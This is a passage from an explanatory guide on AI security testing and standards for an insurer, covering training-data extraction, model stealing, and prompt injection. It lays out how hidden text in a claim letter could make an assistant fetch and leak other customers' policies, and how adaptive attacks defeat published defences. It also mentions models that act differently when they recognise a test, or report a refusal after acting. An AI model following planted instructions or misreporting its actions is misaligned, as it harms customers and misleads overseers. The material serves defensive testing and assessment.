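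To check whether a reconstruction reveals training data or only general patterns, the insurer can compare it with photographs from the archive and with similar photographs that weren't used in training. If it resembles the archive photographs more closely, the model has leaked something specific to them. If not, the insurer can conclude only that the tester's search method didn't find a leak.

Language models can reproduce their training data word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which early versions of ChatGPT, when prompted to repeat one token many times, began to output long passages of it. They also cite work in which open models reproduced later training examples when given only the markers that precede a user's message. The first step of Microsoft's scanner uses the same weakness for defence.

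This would matter if the supplier offered to fine-tune the claims assistant on old letters. The insurer could first add invented letters to the training data, each with a random claim number, and repeat some of them several times. After training, the tester gives the model the start of each letter and ranks the true number against 9,999 other random numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. A number the model hasn't memorised would come first only once in 10,000 tries. The tester should also let the model write freely and search the results for real names and policy numbers. Finding none means only that these prompts didn't work, just as ordinary questions wouldn't have exposed the passages in ChatGPT.

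### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can steal a very simple model with a few queries. The three-number classifier from the earlier examples, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, gives scores of 0, 2, −3 and 1 for the inputs (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These four queries reveal every weight. For a deep network, an attacker normally settles for distillation, which produces only an imitation of the model.

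An outsider can still recover part of a large model exactly from its outputs. A language model's last layer turns a list of h hidden values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are two hidden values and three tokens, and the third token's score is always the sum of the other two. Every list of scores then lies on the same plane, whatever the prompt, so an outsider can infer that h is 2. If h is 2,048, the outsider collects somewhat more than 2,048 lists and finds that each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The outsider can then use standard algebra to calculate the layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of the hidden values.

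*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. The paper estimates that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. Because the attack recovers only one of many layers, it doesn't produce a working copy, but it shows that an interface working as designed can reveal details the provider meant to keep secret. The attack relied on options for reading and adjusting token probabilities, so restricting those options is a more direct remedy than limiting queries.

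Distillation is the larger commercial threat. In 2026 Anthropic said that rival AI companies had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. Outsiders can't fully check this claim because Anthropic holds the logs.

The insurer can test its own exposure by hiring someone to copy the damage grader through the service it might offer to repair shops. The tester gets a fixed number of queries, trains a copy, and measures how often it agrees with the grader on new photographs. This rate should be compared with that of a model trained without any of the grader's answers. If the copy agrees on 88% of photographs and the other model on 85%, the queries helped the tester very little. A low rate applies only to that tester and that number of queries, and a more skilled tester or one with more queries might make a closer copy.

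### Setting a query limit

In provision 5.2.2-2, ETSI lists a query limit among the controls a developer could put on an outside interface, but gives no number. The developer can use the copying test to set one. If a useful copy of the grader takes 100,000 answers, an attacker limited to 200 a day per account needs 500 days to collect them. With 50 accounts, the attacker needs ten days, so the insurer has to verify who its customers are and look for accounts that behave alike.

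ETSI's mitigation report lists query limits as a defence against both model theft and data extraction, but they are much less effective against a targeted membership test. An attacker who wants to know whether one vintage car was in the training data can train the reference models on his own computer and then needs only one answer from the grader, as long as it includes the probability. If the service returns only the grade, he gets at most two bits per query, which makes both this attack and copying harder. Repair shops would lose the scores, which they may want for deciding when to ask for a second opinion, so the insurer could offer an "uncertain" flag instead and repeat both tests with the flag included.

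## Testing language models and agents for prompt injection

An attacker may need only one letter to attack the insurer's claims assistant, whereas copying the damage grader takes thousands of queries. Indirect prompt injection ranked first among the insurer's threats. Prompt injection is also first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, as reproduced by the software vendor Respan.

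ETSI's testing report is little help with prompt injection because it leaves out integration testing, and injection causes harm through the links between a letter, a model and a database. ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), a technical report that sets no requirements, describes the threat. ETSI suggests good data hygiene, evaluation before deployment, user training and technical guardrails against indirect injection, but the report's clause on the subject gives no test procedure.

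### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A well-written database program receives commands and data separately. If a customer types a command into the surname field, the program stores it as an odd surname. A language model has no such separation. The claims software joins the insurer's instructions, I, and the customer's letter, D, into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates

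P(next token | I, D)

from the whole sequence. Any token in the letter can affect the result, and some of them have to, or the assistant couldn't summarise the letter.

Developers put markers around the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens, like the rest of the input, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey instructions planted in a document. The model can still misjudge whether a sentence is a fact to report or an order to follow, because that depends on the sentence's meaning.

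Prompt injection is harder to detect because honest letters can contain similar phrases. A customer might write, "Please ignore my last letter and use the enclosed estimate." The assistant should pass this request to the claims handler, but a filter that blocked every letter containing such a phrase would block it. According to the security vendor SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions.

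### From a claim letter to the policy database

Suppose a fraudster sends the insurer a PDF letter containing text that a person can't see on the page. If the assistant's login still gives access to the whole policy database, the attack could go like this:

1. A program extracts all the text from the PDF, including the hidden part.
2. The claims software adds the insurer's instructions and sends everything to the language-model supplier.
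3. The model follows the hidden text and asks to open another customer's policy.
4. The claims software opens the policy with the assistant's login and returns the record to the model.
5. The model copies the record into its next output.

The fraudster still needs a way to receive that output, which normally goes to a claims handler. The data could get out if the assistant also drafts replies to customers, or if the handler's screen automatically loads pictures from web addresses in the summary, because an address can contain the stolen data. A fraudster who only wants a larger payment doesn't need to receive the output and can use the hidden text to instruct the model to leave an unfavorable fact out of the summary.

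Security researchers have demonstrated similar leaks in commercial products. The browser maker Brave, as quoted by the login-software company Auth0, tested Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. When a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit post, Brave's researchers extracted the email address from the user's Perplexity account page. In another browser, Opera Neon, hidden instructions on a web page sent the agent to Opera's account site and then back to the attacker's site. In both cases the user's request was harmless, but the agent was logged in as the user and could open private pages.

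### Why the image tests fit poorly

The tests of the damage grader limited how far each colour value could move. Text has no natural equivalent of this limit. Deleting "not" from a letter is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while the handler won't notice an added page of hidden text, even though that is a large edit. The attacker also writes the whole letter, so there is no original to measure changes against.

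Gradient attacks are harder to use on language models than on image models, because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly on text.

The harm from an injection depends on the assistant's tools and permissions, whereas a wrong grade is a failure whatever the rest of the system does. An injected request for another customer's policy does no damage if the database blocks it. The same model could therefore pass a test at one company and fail it at another.

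The results also vary between runs because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. The same letter may produce a harmless summary in one run and an unauthorised lookup in another.

### A test procedure

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 tests: 14 for applications, 7 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. One covers direct prompt injection and another covers indirect injection. Other tests relevant to the insurer cover leaks of sensitive data, the limits on an agent's behaviour, and plug-ins that exceed their boundaries. OWASP still lists the guide as an incubator project. The OWASP AI Exchange, a sister project, gives more detailed steps in *AI security testing*, which the insurer can adapt as follows.

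The testers start by writing down what the assistant must never do and how they would notice if it did.

| Forbidden outcome | What the testers check |
|---|---|
| The assistant opens a policy unrelated to the claim | The database's access log |
| A customer's data leaves the insurer's network | Outgoing traffic, searched for codes planted in invented customer records |
| The assistant changes a record or sends a message | The log of its actions |
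| The summary omits or reverses a fact that affects payment | An assessor compares it with the letter |

Next, the testers list every channel that brings in text from outside. Besides the letter, these include attachments, scanned pages, file names, repair invoices, earlier correspondence, and the free-text fields in the policy database, which a customer may have filled in months before making a claim. The testers should send their text the way a customer would. Pasting it straight into the model's input bypasses the filters and the text-extraction program, either of which might stop an attack or let one through.

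Third, the insurer must decide how much effort to allow the attacker in the test. A real fraudster can send only a few letters and sees little of the result, but he can rent the same language model and practise on it. The insurer might give two specialists a week and run an automated search with 2,000 attempts for each forbidden outcome. The specialists and the search would both have a full description of the defences. Some attacks should span several letters about the same claim, because OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to a single message doesn't predict resistance over a long session.

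Testers can reasonably start with a public collection of known attacks, but they have to adapt those attacks to the insurer's own defences. If a filter screens incoming letters, for example, they look for wording that gets past it and that the model still follows. They should also send ordinary letters through the system to count how many the filter wrongly blocks.

Testers run every letter several times. If an attack works in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The test report should give the attack's success rate for each letter instead of a single pass or fail. When testers calculate confidence limits, they count ten runs of one letter as one letter.

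The score should depend on what the system did, not on the model's own account, because a model may write that it has refused a request after the software has already opened the record. As in the image tests, testers can send an honest letter, then send a copy with hostile text added, and compare the two logs. The added text shouldn't cause any new lookups. For summaries, some testers use a second language model as a judge, but Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be fooled, so people should check a sample.

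The testers should also check the permissions without the model. They use the assistant's login to request an unrelated policy directly from the database, which should refuse every time. If the database returns the policy even once, the access rules are faulty, and the insurer can fix them like any other software error.

The insurer repeats the tests whenever it changes the model version, instructions, tools, permissions or filters. Rerunning old attacks shows whether a change has reopened a known vulnerability, but the testers also need new attacks because developers may have trained the latest model on the old ones. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the insurer should also retest on fixed dates.

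### How small risks add up

Anthropic has reported that an attacker combining several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, a figure the company doesn't regard as a solved problem, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

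If each hostile letter succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an insurer that receives n = 100 of them a year would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one successful attack.

To bring that chance down to 5%, the insurer would need an attack success rate of about 0.05% per letter. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about 5,800 independent attacks with no successes, far more than a team of testers could write by hand.

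Real attempts aren't independent, however. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible goals. Ten of them have a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the other 90 can't succeed at all. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each goal the attacker has achieved about 10% of them, not 63%.

Published results follow this pattern. The table uses figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and from Anthropic's system cards, which report the developer's test results for each new model. The figures appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

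| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
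| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, but the single-attempt rate underestimates it by far more, so a buyer should ask for the attack success rate after many attempts. In other cases, the formula could underestimate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failure and improve.

### What the 2026 results say about a particular system

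The setting affects whether prompt injection succeeds at least as much as the model does. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same kind of attack usually succeeded eventually through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment. The newer model isn't necessarily weaker, since the attacks may have been stronger.

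TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when attacks were typed directly into a chat, but higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The insurer's letters are outside content, so a supplier's failure rate for direct attacks would understate the risk.

On the benchmark in the last two rows of the table, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 2.0% against Opus 5. These differences are large, but Anthropic published the comparison and its own model ranked first, so an independent replication would be useful.

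The best result so far is for browser agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if each scenario counts as an independent test, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so OpenAI tells readers of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to consider evidence that it did so alongside an absence of failures.

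### Benchmarks for agents

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent an ordinary task, such as rescheduling a meeting, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. This is close to the insurer's situation, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so developers can tune a defence until it blocks them.

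LivePI, a newer benchmark, reports results separately for each channel. The table combines three Wizwand leaderboards from May 2026: *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* and *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Overall | Email (50 cases) | Group chat (15 cases) |
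|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 100% |

The overall score leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. Email is the channel most like claim letters, and GLM-5 does much better on it than GPT-5.3-Codex, even though GLM-5's overall score is slightly worse. But if the insurer also let the assistant read its staff's group chat, every model in the table would be a poor choice.

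The samples are small. The 2% for Opus 4.6 is one success in 50 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then. The insurer can use such a table to choose which models to test, but it needs to run the test with its own letters, tools and permissions.

### Defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's own rules) and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used attacks that adapt to the defence, in which a program proposes texts, scores the results and revises the most promising texts. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

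Spotlighting, which PYMNTS lists among the defences that Microsoft uses, marks off trusted text from untrusted text. Another defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained on known injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

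Separate detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, did little better. The search evaded three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every case. An insurer that relies only on an automated tool may therefore overestimate a system's security.

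These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often a fraudster would do so. The researchers allowed large amounts of computing power, and their search used the detector's confidence scores, which a person posting a claim letter can't see. The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

### Filters and training, or a restricted assistant

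The insurer can try to stop the model from obeying hostile letters, or it can limit what happens when the model does obey one. Filters and training are meant to stop the model from obeying, and the best evidence for them is the recent fall in attack success rates. The success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In the coding environment, safeguards around Opus 4.8 reduced the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. Such safeguards are also easy to add, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send most of the hostile letters an insurer receives.

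This approach is weak against persistent attackers. Even with safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A restricted design assumes that some letters will fool the model. The simplest version is the limit from the insurer's threat model, which lets the assistant open only the policy for the current claim. A more flexible one, information-flow control, labels data by source:

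1. The claims software labels the customer's letter as untrusted.
2. Anything the model produces after reading the letter gets the same label.
3. Before the assistant uses a tool, an ordinary program checks the label against fixed rules.
4. If the rules don't allow untrusted text to trigger that action, the program blocks it.

The program never interprets the letter, so the wording can't change what the program does. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, to prevent indirect injection by fixed rules rather than by probability. This is the strongest argument for restricted designs, but it rests more on how they work than on test results, because none of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was a restricted design.

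The guarantee depends on the quality of the labels and rules. If the software treats everything in the policy database as trusted, a hostile note a customer types into a free-text field gets past the check. Strict rules also prevent some useful work. For instance, an assistant that can open only one policy can't look for the same photograph in other customers' claims.

For the insurer's top-ranked threat, restricting the assistant's access protects customers better than improving the filter. Suppose a better filter halves the success rate per hostile letter from 1% to 0.5%. With 100 hostile letters a year and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 39%, but a single success could still expose any customer's record. Limiting the assistant to one policy leaves the chance at 63%, but a successful attack could no longer expose other customers' records.

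Restricting the assistant's access doesn't prevent a false summary, because the assistant is still allowed to read and describe the letter. Filters and training still help with that risk. The insurer can also convert each letter to an image and extract only the visible text, which removes most hidden instructions but not visible ones. For claims above a set amount, a handler should read the original letter before approving the payment.

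## Assessing a system against the standards and the law

The insurer now has a threat model, provenance records, signed model files and several test reports. An assessor, who may be an outside auditor or one of the insurer's own staff, has to judge from these whether the system is secure. The assessor can use ETSI EN 304 223 as the checklist.

### The standard as a whole

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. The standard covers systems meant for real use, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research.

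The standard has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gives the total as 72 for the April version, and the European Standard has the same number. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall", which makes them requirements. The other 23 use only "should", so a company can ignore them and still conform.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a requirement | Recommendation only |
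|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: informing users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |

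Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. For example, an operator must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs.

In the end-of-life phase, a company must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when it retires a model. The insurer, however, wants to keep version 4 of the damage grader in case a later version turns out to be poisoned. It should therefore record version 4 as a reserve copy, with an owner and a deletion date, so that nobody mistakes it for a retired model that should have been deleted.

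Besides developers, system operators and data custodians, the standard defines two groups it aims to protect. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system, such as the insurer's claims handlers. Affected entities are, in ETSI's wording, individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on them. This definition is odd because it leaves out people who are directly affected by a system but don't use it. For example, a driver whose repair shop sends in the photographs never uses the damage grader, but its grade directly affects his payment. The insurer should treat him as an affected entity anyway.

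Some of the evidence has to come from suppliers. A company that works with an outside provider must carry out a due diligence assessment, and ETSI recommends that it also make sure the provider follows the standard. An assessor can't finish evaluating the claims assistant until the language-model supplier has answered some questions.

### What the standard leaves open

EN 304 223 specifies what to do but rarely how well it must be done. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model, application and system they release as part of a security assessment, and 5.2.5-2 requires operators to test before deployment. Neither provision specifies which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what result counts as a pass. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 only recommends independent testers, so the engineers who trained the damage grader may also test it.

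The wording of 5.1.2-2 looks stricter, requiring developers and operators to ensure that a system is designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Hardly any image model would conform under a literal reading, since even the leading models on RobustBench misclassify more than a quarter of small test pictures under attack. Under a loose reading, resisting one weak attack would be enough. Assessors have to choose a reading between these two, and they may choose differently.

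Other provisions can be assessed with a yes or no, such as those on publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy and releasing hashes of model components.

The standard reasonably leaves out pass marks. It applies to both image models and chatbots, and a limit of 8 colour levels can't be applied to text. A fixed mark would also soon go out of date, given how quickly success rates for prompt injection have fallen. The insurer therefore has to set its own pass marks, and should do so before testing. For the assistant, it might require that none of 2,000 automated attempts gains access to another customer's policy. For the grader, it might require a failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence, on rotated and darkened photographs.

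### The companion documents

Two other ETSI documents are meant to help people apply the standard. ETSI (2025) published the first, the guide TR 104 128, in May 2025. It goes through each provision with examples for four kinds of organisation. Two of these resemble the insurer: a firm that further trains an open-access classification model to detect fraud, and a firm that builds a chatbot on a rented language model.

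The guide makes some vague words more definite. For example, "regularly" can mean continuously to weekly where the risk is high, and quarterly or yearly where it is low. The guide also states that organisations follow the recommendations in the specification "unless they are not appropriate". An assessor could use this to ask the insurer for a written reason for each recommendation it skipped, although a technical report can't make a recommendation ("should") into a requirement ("shall").

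The guide can inform a test plan, but it expressly leaves out how to verify that a system conforms. TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, covers that, and EN 304 223 refers to it for guidance on evaluating and validating systems against the provisions. TS 104 216 was still in development when ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026, a month after publishing it, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British trade association techUK. Conformity with EN 304 223 doesn't depend on using either companion document. If the insurer's contract specifies only "assessed against EN 304 223", the supplier can choose its own method, so the contract should name the method too.

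### Five provisions applied to the insurer

Suppose an assessor checks whether the insurer meets five provisions. She first reads the documents and gives a provisional verdict on each provision, then tests the system.

| Provision | Evidence she asks for | What she finds | Documents only | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6: permissions on other systems shall be only those the AI system needs | Access rules; a live request with the assistant's login | The rules allow one policy per claim, but the database also returns an unrelated policy | Met | Not met |
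| 5.1.4-3: where human oversight is a control, technical measures shall support it | The oversight procedure; logs of 50 large claims | Handlers are told to read the original letter, but in 19 of the 50 claims nobody opened it | Met | Not met |
| 5.2.2-5: incident and recovery plans shall be created, tested and maintained | Both plans; a trial restoration of version 4 | The plans exist, but version 4 no longer starts because the insurer has updated a library | Met | Not met |
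| 5.2.5-2: operators shall test before deployment | The test report; the hash of the tested model | The report predates deployment, and the hash matches the model in use | Met | Met |
| 5.2.5-2.1: testers should be independent | The testers' names and employer | The engineers who trained version 7 also tested it | Not followed | Not followed |

The insurer meets all four requirements on paper but only one in practice. It wrote its documents in good faith, but someone wrote a sensible access rule and someone else configured the database incorrectly.

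Another problem in the second row is that the insurer's procedure tells people what to do, while the provision calls for technical measures. The claims software could block a large payment until the handler has opened the letter. That still wouldn't show that the handler had read it, so the assessor might also plant a few false summaries and count how many the handlers catch. Her sample is small, but 19 failures in 50 claims are enough to show that the lapse isn't rare. The true failure rate is probably between about 26% and 52%.

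The fourth row is marked "met". The testers rotated and darkened 300 photographs but did not try any gradient-based attacks. The provision doesn't require such attacks, so the verdict stands, but a reader who sees only "met" might assume that the grader resists them. The assessor should state the scope of the tests beside the verdict.

An insurer must meet every requirement to conform to the standard, which has no partial grades, so one that meets 48 of the 49 provisions containing requirements doesn't conform. Missing a recommendation doesn't affect conformity. The number of missed provisions is a poor measure of danger, though. An unrestricted login exposes every customer's record, so the insurer should fix it well before it rewrites its training slides.

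The same comparison helps when the insurer receives an assessment from a supplier. A paper-only assessment tends to cite policies, plans and signed statements as evidence, without log extracts, a model hash or any tests the assessor ran herself. It may also report no failures. The insurer can ask which provisions the assessor tested, on which version, and what went wrong, and a supplier whose assessor did this work can answer quickly.

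### When an update needs a new test

Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends, but doesn't require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and carry out a new security evaluation. The standard doesn't define "major". Provision 5.2.5-1 partly makes up for this by requiring testing of all models released to operators or end-users. When the insurer retrains the damage grader, version 8 is a new set of weights that claims handlers will use, so it needs its own tests even if the data changed only slightly.

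Changes around the model are harder to classify:

- If the insurer lets the assistant approve small payments, the model's weights stay the same, but the insurer should repeat the injection tests along with the threat analysis.
- If an engineer rewrites the instructions to the assistant, the weights again stay the same, but the assistant may behave differently. ETSI recommends logging such changes. The insurer should at least rerun its old attacks.
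- If the supplier replaces the language model, the old results no longer apply. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, which would give the insurer time to test before the switch.
- If the insurer patches a software library, a short check may be enough. It can confirm that the weights have the same hash and that a fixed set of photographs gets the same grades.

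In each case, it helps to ask whether the change could alter the system's answers, its permissions or the ways outside data enters it. The insurer must also tell its claims handlers before it updates a model.

Frequent updates make yearly audits less informative. If the insurer updates the grader every month, a January assessment describes a model that has been replaced by February. ETSI (2026) argues that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" and has published TS 104 008, a specification for automated, continuous conformity assessment. It covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. Automation suits checks such as comparing hashes or requesting a forbidden policy every night, but people still have to judge whether last year's threat model fits the business.

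### What EU law requires

Standards are voluntary, but the EU AI Act is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness covers errors and faults, including feedback loops in systems that keep learning, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves. Where appropriate, the provider must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Like EN 304 223, the article sets no numerical pass mark.

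These duties apply to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

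The damage grader is probably not high-risk. The list in the original Act includes insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. If the same company used a model to price health policies, that model would be on the list. The company would be its provider if it had developed the model and put it into service under its own name.

The supplier of the claims assistant's language model may have separate duties under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These protections should make the weights harder to steal or tamper with, but they don't cover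 what the assistant can open with the insurer's login.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the product's declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. The manufacturer must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. A grader that the insurer uses only in-house isn't a product on the market, but if the insurer sold repair shops an app containing the grader, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably apply to the app.

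### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

Meeting EN 304 223, ETSI's European Standard on AI security, doesn't prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. EN 304 223 isn't a harmonised standard, because ETSI developed it outside the Commission's request for the Act. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue accordingly lists "None" under directives or regulations.

A harmonised standard normally has an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of the law, but EN 304 223 has no annexes. It notes that the developers it covers can be providers under the AI Act and the operators can be deployers, but it doesn't link any provision to Article 15. A provider can still use an assessment against EN 304 223 as evidence, but has to argue, requirement by requirement, why that evidence is enough.

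The standard meant to supply the presumption of conformity, prEN 18282, is still a draft, as the "pr" indicates. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) directly supports Article 15(5) and includes an annex on its relationship to the AI Act. The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, almost 11 months before the first high-risk duties begin. That leaves some room for delay, but the Commission must also cite the standard in the Official Journal before it can supply the presumption. According to its cover, the draft "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice, so suppliers cannot yet claim a presumption of conformity from it.

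The draft differs from ETSI's standard in content as well as legal role. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems in Article 15(5). It has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, and on what the tester assumes the attacker knows. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and covers threats to generative models.

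CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but these may be less exact than they sound. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for pass marks for every kind of attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may also use another measure, as long as they justify the choice in their technical documentation. Assessors will therefore still need to use their judgement, and they will have more things to assess.

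### General or AI-specific standards

In its 2023 report on standardisation, ENISA argued that existing general standards can reduce many of the risks to AI systems if guidance explains how to apply them. Its main examples were ISO/IEC 27001 (information security management) and ISO 9001 (quality management). An AI system is still largely software, and companies already have staff and auditors who know these standards. ENISA also saw gaps in the standards, especially in tracing data and AI components and in methods for testing machine learning. Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 cover how an organisation manages its work, so they don't show that a particular model is secure.

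ENISA turned this view into three layers in its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023). The first is ordinary security for computers, networks and software. The second deals with threats specific to AI, and the third with the needs of a sector. For the insurer, patching servers belongs to the first layer and testing for prompt injection to the second. Spotting staged accidents and following the EU's digital resilience rules for financial firms belong to the third. ETSI later referred readers to the framework under four of the 13 principles in EN 304 223.

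The UK government argued that AI needs its own code because of data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" and differences in how people manage data. ETSI (2026) used almost the same list when it announced the European Standard. In the UK's consultation, 80% of respondents supported the approach, according to *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published*. That figure measures support among people who chose to reply, not whether a separate standard works better than an adapted one.

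The insurer's assessment partly supports both sides. All five provisions would make sense for ordinary software, and an experienced auditor with no knowledge of machine learning could have found the faulty database rule. But she might not have known that the assistant can follow instructions in a customer's letter, and so might have had no reason to try the assistant's login. An AI-specific standard helps by listing the risks to look for, whereas a general one only requires that someone has assessed the risks.

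The CEN-CENELEC draft covers only risks specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards, a division much like the one between ENISA's first two layers. The insurer can do the same by keeping its existing security audit and adding the AI provisions that the audit doesn't cover. Repeating the questions about passwords and backups in a separate AI audit would cost more and reveal little.

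### ISO/IEC and NIST

Several other documents cover the same ground, and most are drafts. ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to give guidance on security threats to AI systems. The May 2026 text of prEN 18282 takes definitions of data poisoning and model theft from it, citing it as a draft international standard. If those definitions change, CEN-CENELEC may have to update the final version of prEN 18282 to match.

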